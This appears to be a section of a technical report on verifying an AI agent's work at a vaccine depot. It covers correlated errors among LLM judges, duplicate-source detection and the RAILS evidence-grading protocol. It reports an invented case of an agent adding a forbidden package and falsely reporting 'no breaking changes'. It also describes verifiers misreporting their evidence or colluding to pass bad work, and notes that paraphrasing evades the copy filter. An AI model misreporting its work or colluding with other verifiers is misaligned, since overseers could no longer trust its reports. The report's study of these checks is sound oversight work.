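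Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the task that an entailment validator performs. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. To express how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli divides the number of judges *n* by a factor that grows with the average correlation *φ* between their errors:

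effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*].

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong, so a router that treated unanimous verdicts as almost certainly right would have been wrong on about one in eleven of them.

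On one set of items, a majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. A panel can still do better than its average member, so it is useful to a depot that doesn't know which judge is best. But a test on labelled examples would identify a good judge, and running that one judge costs less than running all nine.

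These numbers may overstate the problem for clear-cut evidence, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also have successors, but greater accuracy does not seem to make models' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

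Studies of other tasks point the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

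Answering questions and forecasting differ from judging evidence, so these numbers do not apply directly to validators. Still, they give the depot little reason to expect a second company's model to catch what the first one missed. A different kind of check is more promising, such as the fixed rules that caught what both model validators missed in the EvidenceNet tests.

A depot can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. For text answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. The depot could ask its validators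 whether a report shows that the room stayed at or below 8 °C, and separately whether it shows that the room went above 8 °C. Two validators that answer yes to both questions should not count towards the threshold.

### Two checkers written from one plan

Ordinary programs can share mistakes too. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines software that prepares records of agents' work for a language-model judge. Two checkers had to confirm that the records met ten requirements. The researchers wrote the checkers separately from the same plan, and the writer of the second did not read the code that contained the first.

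The checkers were tested on 38 deliberately corrupted cases. In 34 of these, the corruption reached files or data that both checkers read. The first checker missed two of the 34 and the second missed one. Using both left one case undetected, so the second checker caught one that the first had missed.

The case that passed both checkers was a tool result with no matching tool call. The plan required calls and results to match one to one, but both checkers verified only that every call had a result, not that every result had a call. At the depot, two checkers with this gap would accept a "no excursions" result for a query that never ran. If the checkers had erred independently at these rates, the expected number of shared misses would have been 2 × 1 / 34, or about 0.06. One case is too few to measure a correlation, but the code shows why both missed it. When the researchers added the missing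 check, it stopped all three cases of this kind in a later test.

The plan also required both checkers to inspect the copies that the judge would read, but neither did. One ran before the copies existed. The other read the archived originals and compared a hash of each text with a second hash of the same text, so the comparison could never fail.

Validators can also fail together when the program that prepares their input leaves something out. In the original records, a formatting program had omitted every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank. When Xia and colleagues gave five models records that ended at the judged step, one model abstained at least once on every blank step. The other four flagged between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct. Voting among the five models could not have restored the missing calls.

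A project can reduce such failures by varying more than the code. *RosettaBitcoin* (Guyot, 2026) describes twelve programs, each in a different programming language, that check Bitcoin transactions. One developer built them all with the same test cases and data source, so Guyot does not treat their agreement as proof that they are correct. For the depot, a different person should write the second checker's requirements and test cases as well as its code.

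### One report on three websites

Sources can appear independent when one has copied another. Suppose the agent finds the claim that the vaccine tolerates 12 hours at 25 °C on three websites, all of which reprinted the same press release. A router that requires three sources would accept the claim even though the press release is its only original source.

The Epistemic Guard software tries to merge such copies before it counts sources. It first removes passages that contain no evidence, then splits the rest into overlapping sequences of words. For example, "The vaccine kept its full potency" contains three four-word sequences: "the vaccine kept its", "vaccine kept its full" and "kept its full potency". To compare two pages, the software divides the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages combined. It also computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each page,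 which changes only slightly after small edits to the text. If the pages are similar enough, they count as one source.

The number of sources a claim needs depends on how much harm it could do if false and on how the agent will use it. A high-hazard claim fails the check if all its support comes from copies of one page.

Maxwell first tested the software on 45 groups of three pages with the same origin, and it merged every group. Further tests used 50 groups for each level of rewriting.

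| Change to the copies | Groups merged into one source |
|---|---|
| New dateline or footer | 100% |
| About 15% of the wording edited | 100% |
| About 30% of the wording edited | 40% |
| About 45% changed, with clauses rearranged | 0% |
| More than 80% rewritten | 0% |

A rough calculation shows why detection fails so quickly. One of the software's limits is a 25% overlap in three-word sequences. If an editor replaces 15% of the words at random, 61% of these sequences survive (0.85³), and the overlap is 0.61 / (2 − 0.61), or 44%. If the editor replaces 30% of the words, 34% of the sequences survive and the overlap is about 21%, just below the limit.

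Maxwell says the method filters out verbatim and lightly edited copies, but not paraphrases. A language model can rewrite a press release in seconds, so this filter offers little protection against someone who wants one claim to look like three. The depot should trace each page to the study or measurement behind it. If all three pages cite the same study, the router should count them as one source, however different their wording.

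### Declaring the evidence behind a verdict

The router can count validators in a similar way if it knows what evidence each one used. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a protocol for deciding whether an agent has done a job before the agent is paid. Every verifier must return its verdict, its confidence and a list of the evidence it relied on. The protocol grades each piece of evidence by where it comes from.

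| Grade | Example at the depot |
|---|---|
| Unsigned statement by the agent | "The batch stayed in range" |
| Statement signed by the agent | The same sentence with the agent's signature |
| Statement signed by a witness | A technician's signed note about the cooling unit |
| Receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | A signed reply from an independent database operator |
| Record from trusted hardware | A count of warm readings made in a protected part of a processor |
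| Cryptographic proof | A proof that the count is correct for the given file |

The grades rise from top to bottom, except that RAILS does not rank witness statements and outside receipts against each other. A verdict gets the grade of the weakest evidence behind it. The parties agree in advance on a minimum grade, and a verdict below it gets a weight of zero. The remaining verifiers vote, with weights based on their past reliability.

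Under this rule, a verifier can get a lower grade for relying on two kinds of evidence than for relying on either one alone. Witness statements and outside receipts aren't ranked against each other, so a verifier that relied on both gets the highest grade below those two, which is the grade for a statement signed by the agent.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate the protocol with an invented coding job. An agent fixes a payment bug but adds a software package that the contract forbids, then reports "no breaking changes". A language-model judge accepts the report and passes the work. The judge discloses that its evidence includes the agent's unsigned report, so its verdict gets no weight. A human reviewer also misses the package, but a simple program finds it, and the client withholds $200 of the $1,500 fee.

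RAILS grades evidence but does not reduce the weight of verifiers that share it. A router could still detect the overlap from the lists. In the coding example, four of the five remaining verifiers relied on the same record of changes to the code, and the fifth relied on test results and a security scan. All of this evidence came from one test machine, so if that machine was faulty or compromised, all five verdicts could be wrong. A depot could require signatures based on three different origins rather than any three signatures. A validator that reads the database and another that reads a dashboard copied from it would then count as one origin.

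More judges cannot make up for missing evidence. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan gave nine models matched reports on sound and defective work. Nothing visible in the reports distinguished the two, and no model approved the sound work more often than the defective work. Across all defective jobs supported only by the agent's own report, the models' approval rates ranged from 0% to 96.7%. Applying the minimum grade reduced the rate to zero for every model, because it excluded all such reports, whether the work was sound or defective.

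The protocol assumes that verifiers report their evidence honestly. A verifier could leave out the agent's unsigned statement to keep its grade up, or list a hardware record it never opened. Its verdict and signature would look normal, so the router could not detect the lie from a single case. RAILS relies on rotating verifiers between jobs, auditing a sample of their lists and looking for verifiers whose verdicts drift from their peers'. Colluding verifiers could keep approving bad work until they were detected, which in simulations took a median of about 547 audit rounds when auditors checked 2% of cases and about 46 when they checked 40%.

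A language model may also misreport its evidence unintentionally, because it can't reliably identify which part of its input influenced its verdict. The depot's router can avoid relying on the model's account by giving a validator only the second logger's record and blocking the validator's access to everything else. The log of what the router sent then shows which evidence the validator could have used.
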